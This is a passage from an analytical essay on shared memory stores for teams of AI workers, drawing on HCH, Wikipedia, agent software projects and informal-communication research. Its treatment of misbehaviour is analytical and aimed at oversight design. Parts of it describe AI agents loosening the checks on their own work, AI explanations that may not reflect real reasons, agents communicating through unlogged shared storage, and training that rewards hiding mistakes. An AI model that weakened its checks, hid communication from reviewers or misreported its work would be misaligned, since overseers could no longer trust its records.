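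Sealed summaries limit how far back a reviewer must go. At the end of each week, someone checks the week's entries, writes a summary with links to them, and freezes it. Later workers cite the summary. The reviewer examines 5 items if the first layer under a conclusion consists of sealed summaries, and 30 if the second layer does. However, summaries leave out detail, and workers are more likely to trust any mistakes they contain. Withdrawing an entry must also reopen the summary that covers it, so the seal can't be permanent.

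Sampling leaves the store as it is and checks only part of it. Suppose 10 of the 200 entries are wrong and a reviewer thoroughly checks 20 chosen at random. The reviewer has a 66 percent chance of finding at least one error, which would alert the parent to a problem in the store. On average, though, the reviewer finds only one of the ten errors, and the other nine remain. Checking the entries that the most other entries depend on would limit damage more for the same effort, but the results would no longer estimate the error rate of the whole store.

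Christiano's plans for supervising AI use sampling for a different purpose, which is deterrence. Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, describes thorough audits at random moments, with severe penalties to deter subversion. If cheating gains 1 unit and an audit always catches it, the penalty has to exceed 99 units when 1 percent of the work is audited, and 9 units when 10 percent is. Penalties can deter only deliberate deception. The staffing worker believed the test arrived in May and would have written the same thing however severe the penalty.

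### Lasting memory in strong HCH

HCH, Christiano's imagined tree of people consulting copies of themselves, is the strictest tree in this discussion. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* describes a less strict version, strong HCH, in which the copies can communicate directly with one another and keep lasting state in a shared external memory that they read and write. According to the FAQ, Christiano means this version when he writes "HCH" without qualification.

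The shared memory lets knowledge build up. Zhu imagines designing a rocket when every person in the tree knows no calculus. Copies that start fresh each time would struggle, but if they can write to a shared memory, each can add a little to what the others have learned, rather like ants in a colony. Zhu is unsure how this would work in detail. Replying to a comment on his original post, Christiano guessed that ten levels of people with ten queries and one day each might "go from no calculus to general relativity". He added that this would at least require pointers, and that most people were less optimistic.

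In Ought's account of strong HCH, every earlier state of a worker's copy stays available, and no message changes one. A worker who wants to consult a copy first receives a pointer to it, @1. Sending @1 a question returns an answer and a new pointer, @2, to the copy as it is after the exchange. The worker can then send @2 a follow-up question, or return to @1 and ask a different question of a copy that has never seen the first. Workers can also include these pointers in messages, so a worker in one branch can question a copy from another.

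Evan Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* uses pointers of this kind in a theoretical result. A pointer can lead to text of any length, including further pointers, so a chain of workers can carry out a long computation, each doing one step and passing on a pointer to the updated memory. With ideally trained models, strong HCH could then answer any yes-or-no question that some computer program is guaranteed to settle. Without pointers, Hubinger's first proof covered only problems that need a limited amount of memory, and a later proof raised that limit. No real system will be ideal, but the proof shows that workers can keep a lasting memory without overwriting anything.

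On this reading, workers pass the memory to one another as fixed snapshots, and there is no board for everyone to browse. The hospital's parent could give all six workers pointers to one another, so that the staffing worker could question the laboratory worker, but the staffing worker would still need a reason to ask about tests. Zhu's phrase "shared external memory" could also describe a board, in which case a reviewer would need read sets, as in any other store.

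Because real people can't be saved and resumed, Ought had different people handle successive messages to the same pointer, with only the workspace to go on. Anything the previous person understood but didn't write down is lost. This wastes effort, but a reviewer can see everything that passed from one person to the next. An AI model that keeps its full context between messages could build up the private understanding that Ought wanted to avoid, unless somebody saves that context too.

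In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Eliezer Yudkowsky complains that the scheme has many free variables, and that a reply that resolves one of his objections tends to make another difficulty worse. Memory is a fair example because it makes the tree more capable, but also means that a reviewer can no longer judge a step from the question and its answers alone.

### Wikipedia without one of its reviewers

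Wikipedia saves every edit with its time and an account name or network address, and anyone can look at the history. Whether bad edits get noticed depends on who is checking. In 2011 one of its busiest reviewers repeatedly stopped working, which let researchers see the effect of less checking while Wikipedia kept recording edits as usual.

The reviewer was ClueBot NG, a bot that finds vandalism and reverts it by restoring the earlier text. It went down four times in the first half of the year, for days or weeks at a time. Geiger and Halfaker (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, treated these outages as natural experiments. The time taken to revert an edit almost doubled while the bot was down. At first, people and other tools reverted a smaller share of the edits made during the outages, but they eventually caught up.

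The Signpost's *WikiSym 2013 retrospective* (2013), a summary in Wikipedia's own newspaper, adds that bots made the vast majority of their reverts within a minute of the bad edit, and that no other tool took over these early reverts during the outages. Human reviewers were therefore a slow backup. If workers read a shared store at a steady rate, an error that lasts twice as long reaches about twice as many of them, and correcting it later doesn't correct what they have written in the meantime.

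These figures describe errors that somebody eventually noticed. Cobb (2009) found in *Study of vandalism survival times* that the median piece of vandalism on the English Wikipedia lasted only four minutes, while some subtle kinds survived for months or years. A bot that recognises insults and deleted paragraphs would not catch an entry that gives May instead of March, because a plausible wrong date looks just like a right one. The rare errors that survive for a long time therefore matter more to the hospital than the median.

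### Thirty agents and one approver

Unlike the Wikipedia study, in which a checker was missing, *Instant Software Factories* (Jiang and Lysenko, 2026) describes a project in which a checker approved nearly every change and a fair number of errors still got through.

The project maintained a tool that applies security patches to software packages. About 30 AI agents worked on the tool on a schedule, with no central program directing them. They coordinated only through GitHub, a website where developers keep code, report problems and discuss proposed changes. On each run, an agent read the reports and discussions, did one limited task and stopped. Some agents looked for bugs and filed reports, and others wrote fixes. The number of accepted changes rose from 2.2 a day to about 35, with a peak of 115.

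GitHub kept a thorough record, storing each report, change, test result and approval with its author and time. A second person approved 534 of the 541 merged changes (99 percent). One reviewer approved 502 changes without asking for any alterations.

The 502 approvals over 15 days average more than 33 a day. One person reviewing for eight hours every day would have had about 14 minutes for each approval, and four minutes on the peak day. Jiang and Lysenko say these figures are a reason to doubt that the review was effective. The changes that reached a person may have been fairly good, since an automatic queue rejected 29 failing changes and the agents reviewed one another's work. But of the 450 reported problems that the project marked as fixed, at least 25 had a wrong fix. Seventeen fixes broke another case of the same problem, and eight left part of it unsolved.

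When a fix turns out to be wrong, developers often reopen the original report, and researchers use reopening as a sign of a faulty fix. Nobody reopened any of the 25 reports, so someone counting reopened reports would have found no wrong fixes in the project.

Reports, mostly from agents assigned to hunt for bugs, identified 22 of the 25 wrong fixes within a day of the merge. The project corrected 14 before they reached users, but 7 were released uncorrected. These figures probably make detection look slightly better than it was, because the study followed errors for only 17 days and couldn't include faults that took longer to surface. Still, trying out the software revealed errors that had passed approval. The closest equivalent in the hospital is opening the laboratory's notice rather than rereading the entry about it.

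The agents also wrote 40 of the 58 changes to the project's automated checks, which were used to test their own work. Jiang and Lysenko used two language models as raters, and these classified seven of the agents' changes as loosening the checks. Agents also sped up testing by moving some slow tests to a nightly run, so a fault that those tests would have caught could now enter the code before they ran. People reviewed all these changes, and the project's maintainer personally made all 16 changes to the agents' instructions. Jiang and Lysenko found no sign that agents were trying to cheat, but they didn't test whether the altered checks had let any wrong fixes through.

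Workers can weaken the checks without meaning to. In the hospital, a worker might notice that requiring a source for every observation delays many useful entries, and propose making the source optional. Each such change could seem reasonable, but after several, passing every check would mean less than it did in the first week. Jiang and Lysenko propose judging progress with an evaluator that agents can't edit, including tests hidden from them. They plan an experiment on whether hidden tests reduce wrong fixes, and estimate that detecting a halved error rate would take more than 800 fixes in each group.

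The study covers one company's project, run by that company's own staff, and has no comparison group that used an orchestrator or stricter review, so it can't show whether a shared record makes review better or worse. It does show that "approved by a second person" is a poor measure of checking. A parent would learn more if each approval had to include what the checker did, for example "opened the notice, which is dated 3 March". The parent could also plant known errors and count how many the reviewer catches. A reviewer who finds 2 of 20 provides very little protection, even if every entry is marked as approved.

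### Reasons that aren't in the record

Even by carefully rerunning the work, a reviewer can't establish why a worker wrote an entry. The staffing worker might have blamed the nursing shortage because it had argued for more nurses all year, and then collected good evidence for the claim. The recorded task, sources and read set would still be accurate, and a second worker might reach the same conclusion from them. People who know that a reviewer will read their reasons may also choose which ones to write down.

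The same doubt applies to AI workers. Christiano's plan is to train a system to explain its actions in as much detail as an overseer wants, and Zhu concedes that nothing guarantees the explanations match what went on inside it. He argues that honesty is probably the easiest policy for a system that faces thorough questioning, because its lies would have to be consistent, just as a company that lies about its spending has to make all the numbers add up. This seems right for claims about things that leave traces elsewhere, such as payments, but the argument is weaker for claims about motives, which may leave no trace to compare with the explanation.

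A provenance record lets a reviewer test whether an AI worker's stated reason was its real one. The reviewer can rerun the step with the rosters altered to show no shortage of nurses. If the model's answer still cites a shortage, the rosters weren't its real reason; if the answer changes, they at least played a part. The reviewer can repeat this with each item in the read set, although a model that recognises the test might behave differently in it.

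### Storage outside the record

All of this assumes that the read set is complete, but a store can log only what workers read from it. If two workers share a folder for temporary files, one can leave the other a note there that the store never records. The reviewer would then see two entries that seem to support each other and have no reason to doubt that they are independent.

Workers can find places to communicate without anyone suggesting it. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's test environments found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, and about 700 of the agents later took part in an attack on another company.

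Abrahamsson and colleagues conclude that any state agents share is a communication channel, and recommend separating it between agents, giving each agent its own set of names, and logging its use. For the hospital, the parent would begin by listing every place two workers can both reach, including temporary folders and the software that fetches their documents. It can then close each place or log its use. Each logged place gives the reviewer more to read, so it makes sense to close any that the work doesn't need.

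## Checking what informal conversation supplies that a store may not

If the hospital's parent closes or logs every place where two workers can leave each other notes, the workers also lose the kind of informal conversation people have in a lunch queue. Before accepting that loss, the parent needs to know what such conversation contributes to the work and how much of that a store can replace.

In *Evaluating Video as a Technology for Informal Communication* (1992), Fish, Kraut and colleagues describe informal talk as more frequent, interactive and expressive than communication through official channels. People use it to coordinate work, learn how an organisation behaves, keep up working relationships and settle ambiguous questions. Kraut, Fish, Root and Chalfonte made a similar case in a 1990 chapter on informal communication in organisations.

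Some informal conversations are partly planned. Röcker (2012) reports in *Informal Communication and Awareness in Virtual Teams* that Kraut and colleagues sorted conversations into four kinds. People arranged the first kind in advance and made a special visit to start the second. In the third, someone ran into a colleague and raised a matter they had been meaning to raise. In the fourth, the person who started the conversation had not planned to talk. Nearly 90 percent of conversations in research and development offices belonged to the last three kinds.

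Five functions of informal conversation matter most when a shared store replaces it. Conversation turns up facts nobody was looking for, clears up misunderstandings quickly, teaches people who knows what, lets them speak candidly, and gives them reasons to trust one another.

### Facts that nobody asked for

For *Informal Workplace Communication* (1994), Whittaker, Frohlich and Daly-Jones recorded two professionals for a working week, using a camera in each person's office and a radio microphone that each wore around the site. The two had 294 face-to-face conversations with 97 other people, which took up 31 percent of their working time. About 93 percent were unscheduled, and the average length was 1.9 minutes. Half of those in the participants' own offices lasted less than 38 seconds. The sample is tiny, but the recordings show in detail how a fact reaches someone who hasn't asked for it.

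One of the two, a property surveyor, heard a colleague finish a phone call across the office and asked which building it was about. When the colleague told him, the surveyor volunteered that their firm already acted for the landlord there and that he had done a rent review on the building himself. He also warned his colleague, without being asked, about acting for both sides.

In that conversation, the person who held the fact noticed the person who needed it. Search, titles and alerts are all ways to lead the staffing worker to the entry about the March test. A store could also help the laboratory worker notice the staffing worker if each worker kept a line in it about its current job, such as "comparing infections before and after March with nurse numbers". The laboratory worker would probably see the problem at once on reading that line. If 20 workers each write 30 tokens and read everyone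 else's line, the group reads 11,400 tokens, much less than the 40,000 it would read in titles. The line should describe the comparison but leave out the worker's favourite explanation, because including it would encourage the early agreement that separate first entries are meant to prevent.

Attempts to engineer chance encounters have gone badly. Fish and colleagues tested CRUISER, a desktop video system, with 11 summer students and their 12 mentors at Bellcore, a telecommunications laboratory. Over four weeks, the system sometimes connected two people at a random moment, to imitate passing a colleague in a corridor. The call ended after about three seconds unless one of them chose to continue.

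| Who chose the call | Calls | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A user called a named person | 1,015 | 54% |
| A user asked the system to pick someone | 67 | 18% |
| The system connected two people unasked | 236 | 3% |

Only about seven of the 236 unrequested calls turned into conversations. Kraut, Fish, Root and Chalfonte had concluded from watching people that seeing one another helps them find a partner, a topic and a good moment at the same time. A random call supplies a partner but leaves the topic and timing to chance. Showing workers random entries from a store would probably fail for the same reason, although an unwanted entry is easier to ignore than a face on a screen.

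Röcker also describes an experiment by Kraut and colleagues with two small work groups, one of which had only fairly formal ways to communicate. That group had to schedule meetings to get its work done, and because scheduling took effort, it met less often. Röcker considers this the main reason for its poor performance. With only two groups, other differences between them could explain the result, but the mechanism is plausible and also applies to a store. If posting an entry requires five fields and a source, workers will post fewer small facts.

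### When an entry has been read but not understood

The psychologists Clark and Brennan (1991) explain in *Grounding in Communication* why saying something is not enough to communicate it. In one of their recorded examples, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she answers "no". Alan spoke the question in his first turn, but he had not succeeded in asking it until Barbara showed that she understood.

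Clark and Brennan divide each contribution to a conversation into a presentation phase, in which one person says something, and an acceptance phase, in which the other gives evidence of having understood it. Grounding is the joint process by which both people come to believe that the listener has understood well enough for their current purpose. They need less evidence of understanding for a lunch order than for a dose of medicine.

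An entry in a store is a presentation that may never receive an acceptance. Clark and Brennan list four states that a listener may be in, and each has an equivalent at the hospital:

| State | The listener | The staffing worker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Didn't notice that anyone had spoken | Never saw the entry |
| 1 | Noticed, but didn't hear the words correctly | Saw that there was an entry, but didn't take in the text |
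| 2 | Heard the words correctly | Read that a more sensitive test arrived in March |
| 3 | Understood what the speaker meant | Realised that counts before and after March aren't comparable |

The parent can use a read log to see whether the worker opened the entry, but not to distinguish state 2 from state 3. The staffing worker's comparison goes wrong in any of the first three states.

Clark and Brennan argue that people in conversation look for positive evidence that they have been understood, rather than just assuming that silence means understanding. Listeners commonly provide this evidence by saying "uh huh", continuing to pay attention, or taking a next turn that makes sense only if they understood the last one. The next turn is especially useful because it needs no acknowledgement of its own, which avoids an endless series of acknowledgements.

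A store can use the same device. A tick that marks an entry as seen is about as informative as "uh huh". The staffing worker gives much better evidence of understanding by posting "Compared staffing separately for the months before and after the new test", with a link to the laboratory's entry. This is the worker's next piece of work anyway, so it adds little to the store, and the laboratory worker can see whether the staffing worker understood the fact.

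Which evidence to ask for depends on what the reader has to get right. In a study of British directory enquiries that Clark and Brennan cite, more than 70 percent of callers repeated the telephone number back to the operator. Repetition is a good check on a number, a name or the word "March", but it doesn't show that the reader has understood it. A language model can copy a sentence perfectly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. To check that a reader has understood an entry, a parent should ask it to restate the entry in different words or say what follows from it.

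### What a conversation has and a record lacks

Clark and Brennan also compare media by eight properties that affect how people reach understanding. Face-to-face conversation has exactly the six that email and letters lack, and lacks the two that they have:

| Property | Meaning | Face to face | Email and letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copresence | Both people share the same surroundings | Yes | No |
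| Visibility | They can see each other | Yes | No |
| Audibility | They communicate by speaking | Yes | No |
| Cotemporality | One receives the words at about the time the other produces them | Yes | No |
| Simultaneity | Both can send and receive at once | Yes | No |
| Sequentiality | Their turns stay in order | Yes | No |
| Reviewability | They can go back over earlier messages | No | Yes |
| Revisability | The sender can privately change a message before sending it | No | Yes |

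Clark and Brennan leave out media meant for a broad audience, such as books, so a shared store isn't on their list. By their definitions, it would usually belong with email and letters. They note that even a third party can reread a message that has been kept, which is what a reviewer needs. Revisability covers only changes before sending, so a store can offer it and still never alter a posted entry.

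The missing properties change how the two sides divide the effort. In talk, even a short pause can look like an answer, so people start speaking before they have planned the sentence and let the listener help them finish it. Writers can take as long as they like, but correcting a misunderstanding takes a reader a lot of effort. Clark and Brennan therefore expect writers to work harder to prevent one. Their general principle is that people try to minimise the total effort of both sides, from the start of a contribution until its acceptance.

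Workers can explain every entry in a shared store or let readers ask about the ones they don't understand. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 workers each open 15 entries. Adding 50 tokens of explanation to every entry gives the group 15,000 more tokens to read. If the entries stay short and readers ask about one in ten of those they open, they ask 30 questions. At 50 tokens per question and 50 per answer, with one reader for each message, that adds 3,000 tokens. Asking adds a fifth as much reading, and the author can answer the reader's specific question.

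But asking through a store is slow, so a worker in a hurry will guess instead. If workers check the store every half hour, a question waits 15 minutes on average before the recipient sees it, and the answer waits another 15. Three questions that depend on each other's answers take an hour and a half. Two people at the same desk could settle them in two minutes, which Whittaker and colleagues found typical for an informal conversation.

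Fish and colleagues found that some students and mentors cut the waiting by leaving their video link open for long periods while they worked separately, and asking questions when they needed to. The open link removed most of what Clark and Brennan call start-up costs, the effort of getting someone to notice that you are addressing them.

The same trial showed a weakness of talk without a shared object. Ninety percent of the people interviewed said they couldn't share their work over the link. One mentor happened to call a student while she was working on a problem in her program. She asked for advice, but after a brief discussion the mentor walked to her office so they could look at the screen and printouts together. People reported that their latest CRUISER call had lasted about 4 minutes and their latest face-to-face conversation with the same partner about 30. They mostly used the calls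 to check on progress or arrange a meeting, and did the work itself in person. In the recordings by Whittaker and colleagues, 53 percent of the conversations in the participants' own offices involved documents.

A store has the documents but lacks a quick way to discuss them, so a sensible addition is a short live conversation attached to an entry and saved in the store. The staffing worker could ask "Did every ward switch on the same day?" and get an answer within a minute. If two readers ask the same question, the author should post a clearer entry. A reviewer would have more to read, but could see how the reader came to understand the entry.

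### Learning who knows what by watching others

A staffing worker who knows that the laboratory worker understands infection tests knows whom to ask when no entry answers a question. Researchers call knowledge of who knows what and who knows whom metaknowledge. It is different from knowing about a particular test, such as the March test.

Paul Leonardi tested whether people could learn who knows what and who knows whom by seeing messages between their colleagues. He ran the study at Discover Financial Services, according to *The Unexpected Payoffs of Employee “Eavesdropping”*, an MIT Sloan Management Review interview with him. One of two matched groups of employees received an internal social networking site, which resembled Facebook and made messages between particular people visible to others. *Ambient Awareness* (Leonardi, 2013) reports that after six months, the users' knowledge of who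 knows what was 31 percent more accurate, and their knowledge of who knows whom was 88 percent more accurate. The other group, which didn't have the site, didn't improve.

The comparison group makes it unlikely that people would have learned as much just by spending another six months at the company. The groups were matched instead of randomly assigned, so an unnoticed difference between them could still have contributed to the result. The experiment also measured how accurately people could describe their colleagues' knowledge, not whether they did better work.

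Observers learned from both the content of messages and who they were addressed to. *Social Media, Knowledge Sharing, and Innovation* builds a theory on this, in which third parties learn from exchanges they previously couldn't see. The hospital's store would supply less of this information if it held only polished findings. A reader of the entry "A more sensitive test came into use in March" learns one fact about the laboratory. A reader who sees the laboratory worker give a detailed answer to the cleaning worker's question about how long samples keep also learns whom to ask about samples. So a store should keep questions and answers where other workers can browse them, even after they have served their original purpose.

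This has a drawback, because Leonardi also found that users' beliefs about who knew what became more alike. That helps everyone find the expert if the beliefs are right, but if they're wrong, everyone goes to the same unsuitable person and nobody asks the hospital's quiet specialist.

Visible messages can also make it easier to approach a stranger. Leonardi and Meyer (2015), in *Social Media as Social Lubricant*, studied occasions when employees of a large telecommunications company needed knowledge from a colleague. They expected people who knew the colleague well to ask straight away if the subject was simple. In harder cases, they expected people to do better by first watching the colleague's activity on the company's networking site, then choosing how and when to ask. The data supported these expectations. But the study measured the seeker's satisfaction with the knowledge, so a pleasant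 but mistaken answer could have counted as a success.

### How far work can go with little talk

Volunteers who write free software often have never met and can't rely on one another's time, yet their programs have many interdependent parts. In *Collaboration Through Superposition*, Howison and Crowston explain how these volunteers still build them. Howison took part in BibDesk, a program for managing references, for over four years, and the two researchers then examined the archives of two similar projects. The overwhelming majority of tasks had only one programmer. When a task looked too big for one person, people usually left it until it became easier instead of organising a team.

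One such task was adding a feature for subscribing to lists of publications on the web. BibDesk's founder wanted it in 2003 but never started. In 2007 he added it alone within days, and wrote that it was much easier than he had expected. By then, other developers had built functions for their own purposes that supplied most of what he needed. Howison and Crowston call this superposition, in which each person adds a layer that is useful immediately and that later layers build on.

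A planned rewrite, BibDesk 2.0, failed for the same reason, because the developers would have had to wait weeks or months for one another's work before anything was usable. They agreed that a rewrite was needed and that they would stop adding features to the old version, but they gradually went back to improving it. By June 2010, when the current version was 1.5.2, small additions to the old program had provided most of the features planned for the new one.

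The developers therefore did much of their coordination through the store of code, though they also talked. When Howison wrote a new column for the program's display, he worked alone and sent the others a version that didn't sort properly. The founder's comments helped him fix it in four more hours, and the whole task took about 20. The conversation was brief, came after he had a version to show, and took place on a mailing list that kept a record of it.

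In slides on the theory, Howison lists the conditions for working this way. People must be able to build the product in layers, and to make and distribute copies cheaply. Nobody should be able to take back a layer that others depend on, and the group must have time. The hospital can't wait four years for the infection question to become easier, but it can still borrow the idea that each entry should be useful by itself, so that a worker who later adjusts the counts doesn't have to wait for the entry's author.

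Wikipedia offers evidence on when people need to discuss the work as well as do it. *Coordination in Collective Intelligence*, by Kittur, Lee and Kraut, points out that more editors bring more resources to an article but also make the work harder to coordinate. In *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds in Wikipedia*, Kittur and Kraut (2008) compared two ways of handling this difficulty. Editors can plan an article by discussing it (explicit coordination), or a few of them can do most of the writing, which gives the others a structure to follow (implicit coordination).

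Adding editors improved an article's quality only when they coordinated suitably, and otherwise lowered it. The benefit of concentrating the work among a few editors grew with the number of editors, but the benefit of discussion did not. Both methods helped more while an article was still taking shape. The hospital's workers would therefore gain most from talking on the first day, when they are deciding what counts as an infection and which months to compare. By the second week, when many workers are using the store, having one or two people keep it organized may help more than further discussion.

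The study observed articles that editors had chosen to work on, so it can't fully separate the effect of discussion from whatever led people to discuss an article. The discussions also took place on talk pages, which Wikipedia saves just as it saves edits. Kittur and Kraut's result supports the value of conversation, but it gives no reason to think the conversation has to go unrecorded.

### Mathematics in public

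The Polymath project recorded even unfinished thoughts. In early 2009, the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited anyone to join him on his blog in looking for a more elementary proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which concerns patterns that must appear in any large enough collection of strings of symbols. The existing proof used advanced methods from another field. Gowers asked participants to post small ideas as they had them, including ones that might turn out to be silly, and not to work on the problem alone for long.

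Gowers and Michael Nielsen described the result in *Massively Collaborative Mathematics* (2009). Over 37 days, 27 people wrote about 800 mathematical comments containing about 170,000 words, and by then Gowers thought the core problem was probably solved. The participants later published the proof. The comments show false starts and corrections that a journal article would normally leave out.

This is good evidence that people can do the exploratory part of research in writing and in public, but such a record takes a lot of work to read. At 250 words per minute, someone who joined at the end would need more than 11 hours to read the comments once, without stopping to think about the mathematics. The participants organised their findings in a wiki alongside the blog, which is much the same job as the hospital editor's.

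The project is weaker evidence about candour among ordinary employees. Everyone had volunteered, and two leading participants, Gowers and Terence Tao, already held Fields Medals, among the highest honours in mathematics. A junior researcher looking for a job has more to lose from a public mistake. Nobody counted the ideas that readers had but kept to themselves.

### What people do when someone is watching

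Ethan Bernstein, who later worked on the experiment with routes between cities, studied how being observed affected workers in a huge mobile phone factory in China. For *The Transparency Paradox* (2012), he placed students on the production lines without the other workers knowing they were researchers. The students found that workers had developed faster ways to do their jobs but hid them when managers came by, because following the official method for a while took less effort than explaining the better one.

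Bernstein then had curtains put around some of the lines. Output on those lines rose by about 10 to 15 percent compared with lines that stayed in full view. The workers behind a curtain could still see one another, and the factory still counted the phones they produced. But they could now try something new together without managers watching, and pass on tricks that worked.

This is a serious warning for anyone who wants every step recorded. On the open factory floor, managers had a clear view of behaviour that workers had partly staged for them. A hospital worker who knows that a superior reads every note may likewise post only what looks orderly and keep failed attempts and shortcuts in a private file. But assembling phones is repetitive work, and anyone can count the output. When the output is a judgement about the cause of infections, the parent can't leave workers unobserved and rely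 on the total at the end of the day.

A record with a wider audience can also make people more careful. The US central bank is a rare case where researchers could measure both the gains and the losses. Staff had long taped meetings of the committee that sets interest rates to prepare the minutes, and most members didn't know that the transcripts still existed. In 1993 this became known, and the committee agreed to publish transcripts with a five-year delay. The taping itself hadn't changed, so the main difference was that members now knew outsiders would read what they said.

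Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, used software to identify the topics in each member's remarks before and after the change. Less experienced members, whose reputations were less established, began to cover more topics and cite more figures in discussions of the economy, which suggests they prepared more thoroughly. They also took less part in the back-and-forth when discussing interest rate decisions, which suggests they had become more cautious about disagreeing in front of future readers.

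To compare the two effects, Hansen and colleagues measured how much one member's topics came up in what others said later. By this measure, the less experienced members became more influential, so the gain from discipline seems to have been larger than the loss from conformity. So publishing a record can improve the content of a discussion even while making it stiffer, and people don't forget about the audience even when publication is delayed by five years. The result doesn't prove that interest-rate decisions got better.

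A hospital could get much of the discipline by requiring careful, signed entries for observations, and limit the conformity by giving small groups a space to argue before they post. Each group would then publish its conclusion, its evidence and the strongest objection anyone had raised, but a reviewer wouldn't see the argument. For serious enough matters, the hospital could keep a sealed record of the argument and open it only after something has gone wrong. The central bankers' reaction to a five-year delay suggests, though, that people would still choose their words knowing that the record might be opened.

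People probably need a real conversation to be candid about some things. In the CRUISER trial, many mentors used the video link to ask how work was going but met students in person to give feedback on their performance. One wanted to see the student's subtle reactions. Informal talk also gives people a chance to complain. *Informal communication in organizations* (2022) defines informal communication more narrowly than Kraut's group did, as talk in which colleagues aren't trying to solve a task. It reports that employees think such talk helps them do their jobs. According to the Institute for Public Relations' *At the Water Cooler*, the survey covered 841 employees in Germany. Their opinions are useful evidence about morale but weaker evidence about whether their work improved.

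Trust is the hardest function to isolate. Whittaker and colleagues cite questionnaire studies in which researchers were more likely to know and respect the work of people who sat near them. Röcker cites several studies in which closer teams performed better. In both cases, the causation could run the other way, since people may choose to sit near colleagues they respect, and success makes most teams friendlier. A store can replace one part of trust by letting readers check a claim for themselves. It does much less to make people willing to spend an afternoon helping someone, because that often depends on knowing the person.

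### If the workers are AI models

None of these studies used AI workers, so most of what follows is argument rather than evidence. The functions of informal conversation that depend on careers, friendships and embarrassment should matter less for instances of a model than for people, while those that depend on limited information should matter about as much.

Quick clarification belongs in the second group. A model that reads "the new test came into use in March" can't tell any better than a person whether one ward switched in April. Chu and Shen provide some direct evidence that asking helps, since their agents did much better with short messages when the reader could ask its question first. The wait should also be shorter, since a running model can answer within seconds and doesn't mind the interruption.

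However, the author may no longer be running, since many AI workers stop once they return an answer. If the system has saved the author's context, it can start a copy to answer a question, much as pointers let people question earlier workers in strong HCH. But if the author had read 50,000 tokens, the copy may have to process all of them again to answer a 50-token question. The system can instead give the question and the author's sources to a new worker, which takes less computation but loses anything the author understood and never wrote down.

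Keeping track of who knows what may be easier when the workers are instances of the same model, because they start with the same general knowledge and differ mainly in their instructions and in what they have read. Software could build a directory from the workers' tasks and records of what each has read, so no worker would need to overhear a conversation to find out. The directory would list the laboratory worker as the one that read the laboratory's notices, but it would be less reliable about who had understood them.

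A shared store may lack the candour of informal conversation. A model has no promotion to lose, so it lacks the junior central banker's reason for keeping quiet. But developers may train it on how good its records look to a reviewer. If visible mistakes lower its score, training could favour records that show fewer of them, even if the work hasn't improved. The hidden techniques in Bernstein's factory are a reasonable warning, though only an analogy. Developers could reduce the risk by never penalising a worker for posting a failed check or an uncertainty, and by judging the result separately.

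A model can also fail to share a fact for reasons other than who might read it. In the evacuation task, agents left out facts that only they held until the researchers made them disclose everything. A private space wouldn't have fixed that, but a required field for "facts I have that nobody else has posted" might have.

Trust between instances may need little attention, or may even need discouraging. Someone who has worked beside a careful colleague for years has evidence that the colleague is careful, but an instance that trusts another because they are the same model is trusting something that may share its mistakes. Past accuracy on checked entries would be a better basis for trust. Where people and models use the same store, the people still need the curtains, the friendly conversations and the private feedback. A store designed only for the models could quietly drive people away.

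| Function of talk | Store feature | Evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning up facts nobody asked for | A visible line on each worker's current job | The surveyor who overheard a call, in Whittaker and colleagues; 3% of random calls accepted, in Fish and colleagues | Someone who holds the fact must read the line and see that it matters |
| Clearing up misunderstandings | Live questions attached to entries; readers state what follows from an entry | The account of grounding by Clark and Brennan; Chu and Shen's test with AI agents | Slow if the author is away, and costly if it has stopped running |
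| Learning who knows what | Browsable questions and answers; a directory built from tasks and read sets | Knowledge of who knows what 31% more accurate after six months, in Leonardi | No measure of better work; a shared picture can be wrong |
| Coordinating the work | Small entries that are useful at once; discussion early on; a few people who keep the structure | BibDesk, in Howison and Crowston; Kittur and Kraut on Wikipedia; Polymath | Urgent jobs can't wait for layers to build up |
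| Speaking candidly | Private space for small groups before posting; no penalty for failed checks | Bernstein's curtains; Hansen and colleagues on central bankers, where discipline outweighed conformity | The reviewer doesn't see the private argument; untested with AI workers |
| Building trust | Sources that readers can check; a history of each worker's accuracy | Mostly correlations, in Röcker; easier requests to strangers, in Leonardi and Meyer | Checking a claim doesn't create goodwill between people |

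## Testing a store against messages and a strict tree

The hospital's store now has typed entries, an index, an editor, read logs and live questions. Each of these takes tokens or time, and a strict tree might work as well with less of both. Developers who try a store often change several things at once, as Cursor did when it replaced its shared file with planners, so they can't tell which change helped. A fair trial would change only how workers reach one another's findings.

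### Five ways to run the same job

Suppose a parent gives each task to six AI workers, using fresh instances every time. The trial has five arms:

| Arm | How one worker's finding can reach a sibling |
|---|---|
| Strict tree | Workers report only in their final answers, so the parent has to ask the sibling a new question |
| Relay | Workers also report findings during the job, and the parent forwards any it thinks a sibling needs |
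| Direct messages | A worker writes to a sibling by name |
| Shared store | A worker posts an entry, and any sibling can open it |
| Private store | It can't. The commands and instructions match the shared store's, but workers see only their own entries |

The trial needs a private store because taking notes can help a worker even if nobody else reads them. Suppose the strict tree gets 62 percent of tasks right, the private store 70 percent and the shared store 80 percent. Note-taking then accounts for 8 points of the gain and sharing for the other 10. Someone who compared only the shared store with the tree would credit all 18 points to sharing. When Abrahamsson and colleagues made their store private, joint success fell from nearly every run to none, so note-taking alone was not enough for joint success in that experiment.

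The workers' instructions need as much care as the software. In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026), agents with an empty shared folder never tried to communicate through it. When the researchers put a message from a fictitious agent in the folder, some agents began to exchange data. A store arm could therefore fail just because nobody wrote the first entry. But if only that arm's workers are told to consider what others might know, any improvement could come from the advice rather than the store.

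*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) separates these effects for pairs of coding agents. Some agents don't know that a partner is working in the same code, some know but can't communicate, and some know and can exchange messages. In the five-arm trial, all the workers should know that they have siblings whose findings may matter. Both store arms can add the same sentence, "Any entries from other workers will appear here", which is true even if no entries ever appear.

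### Tasks, answers and budgets

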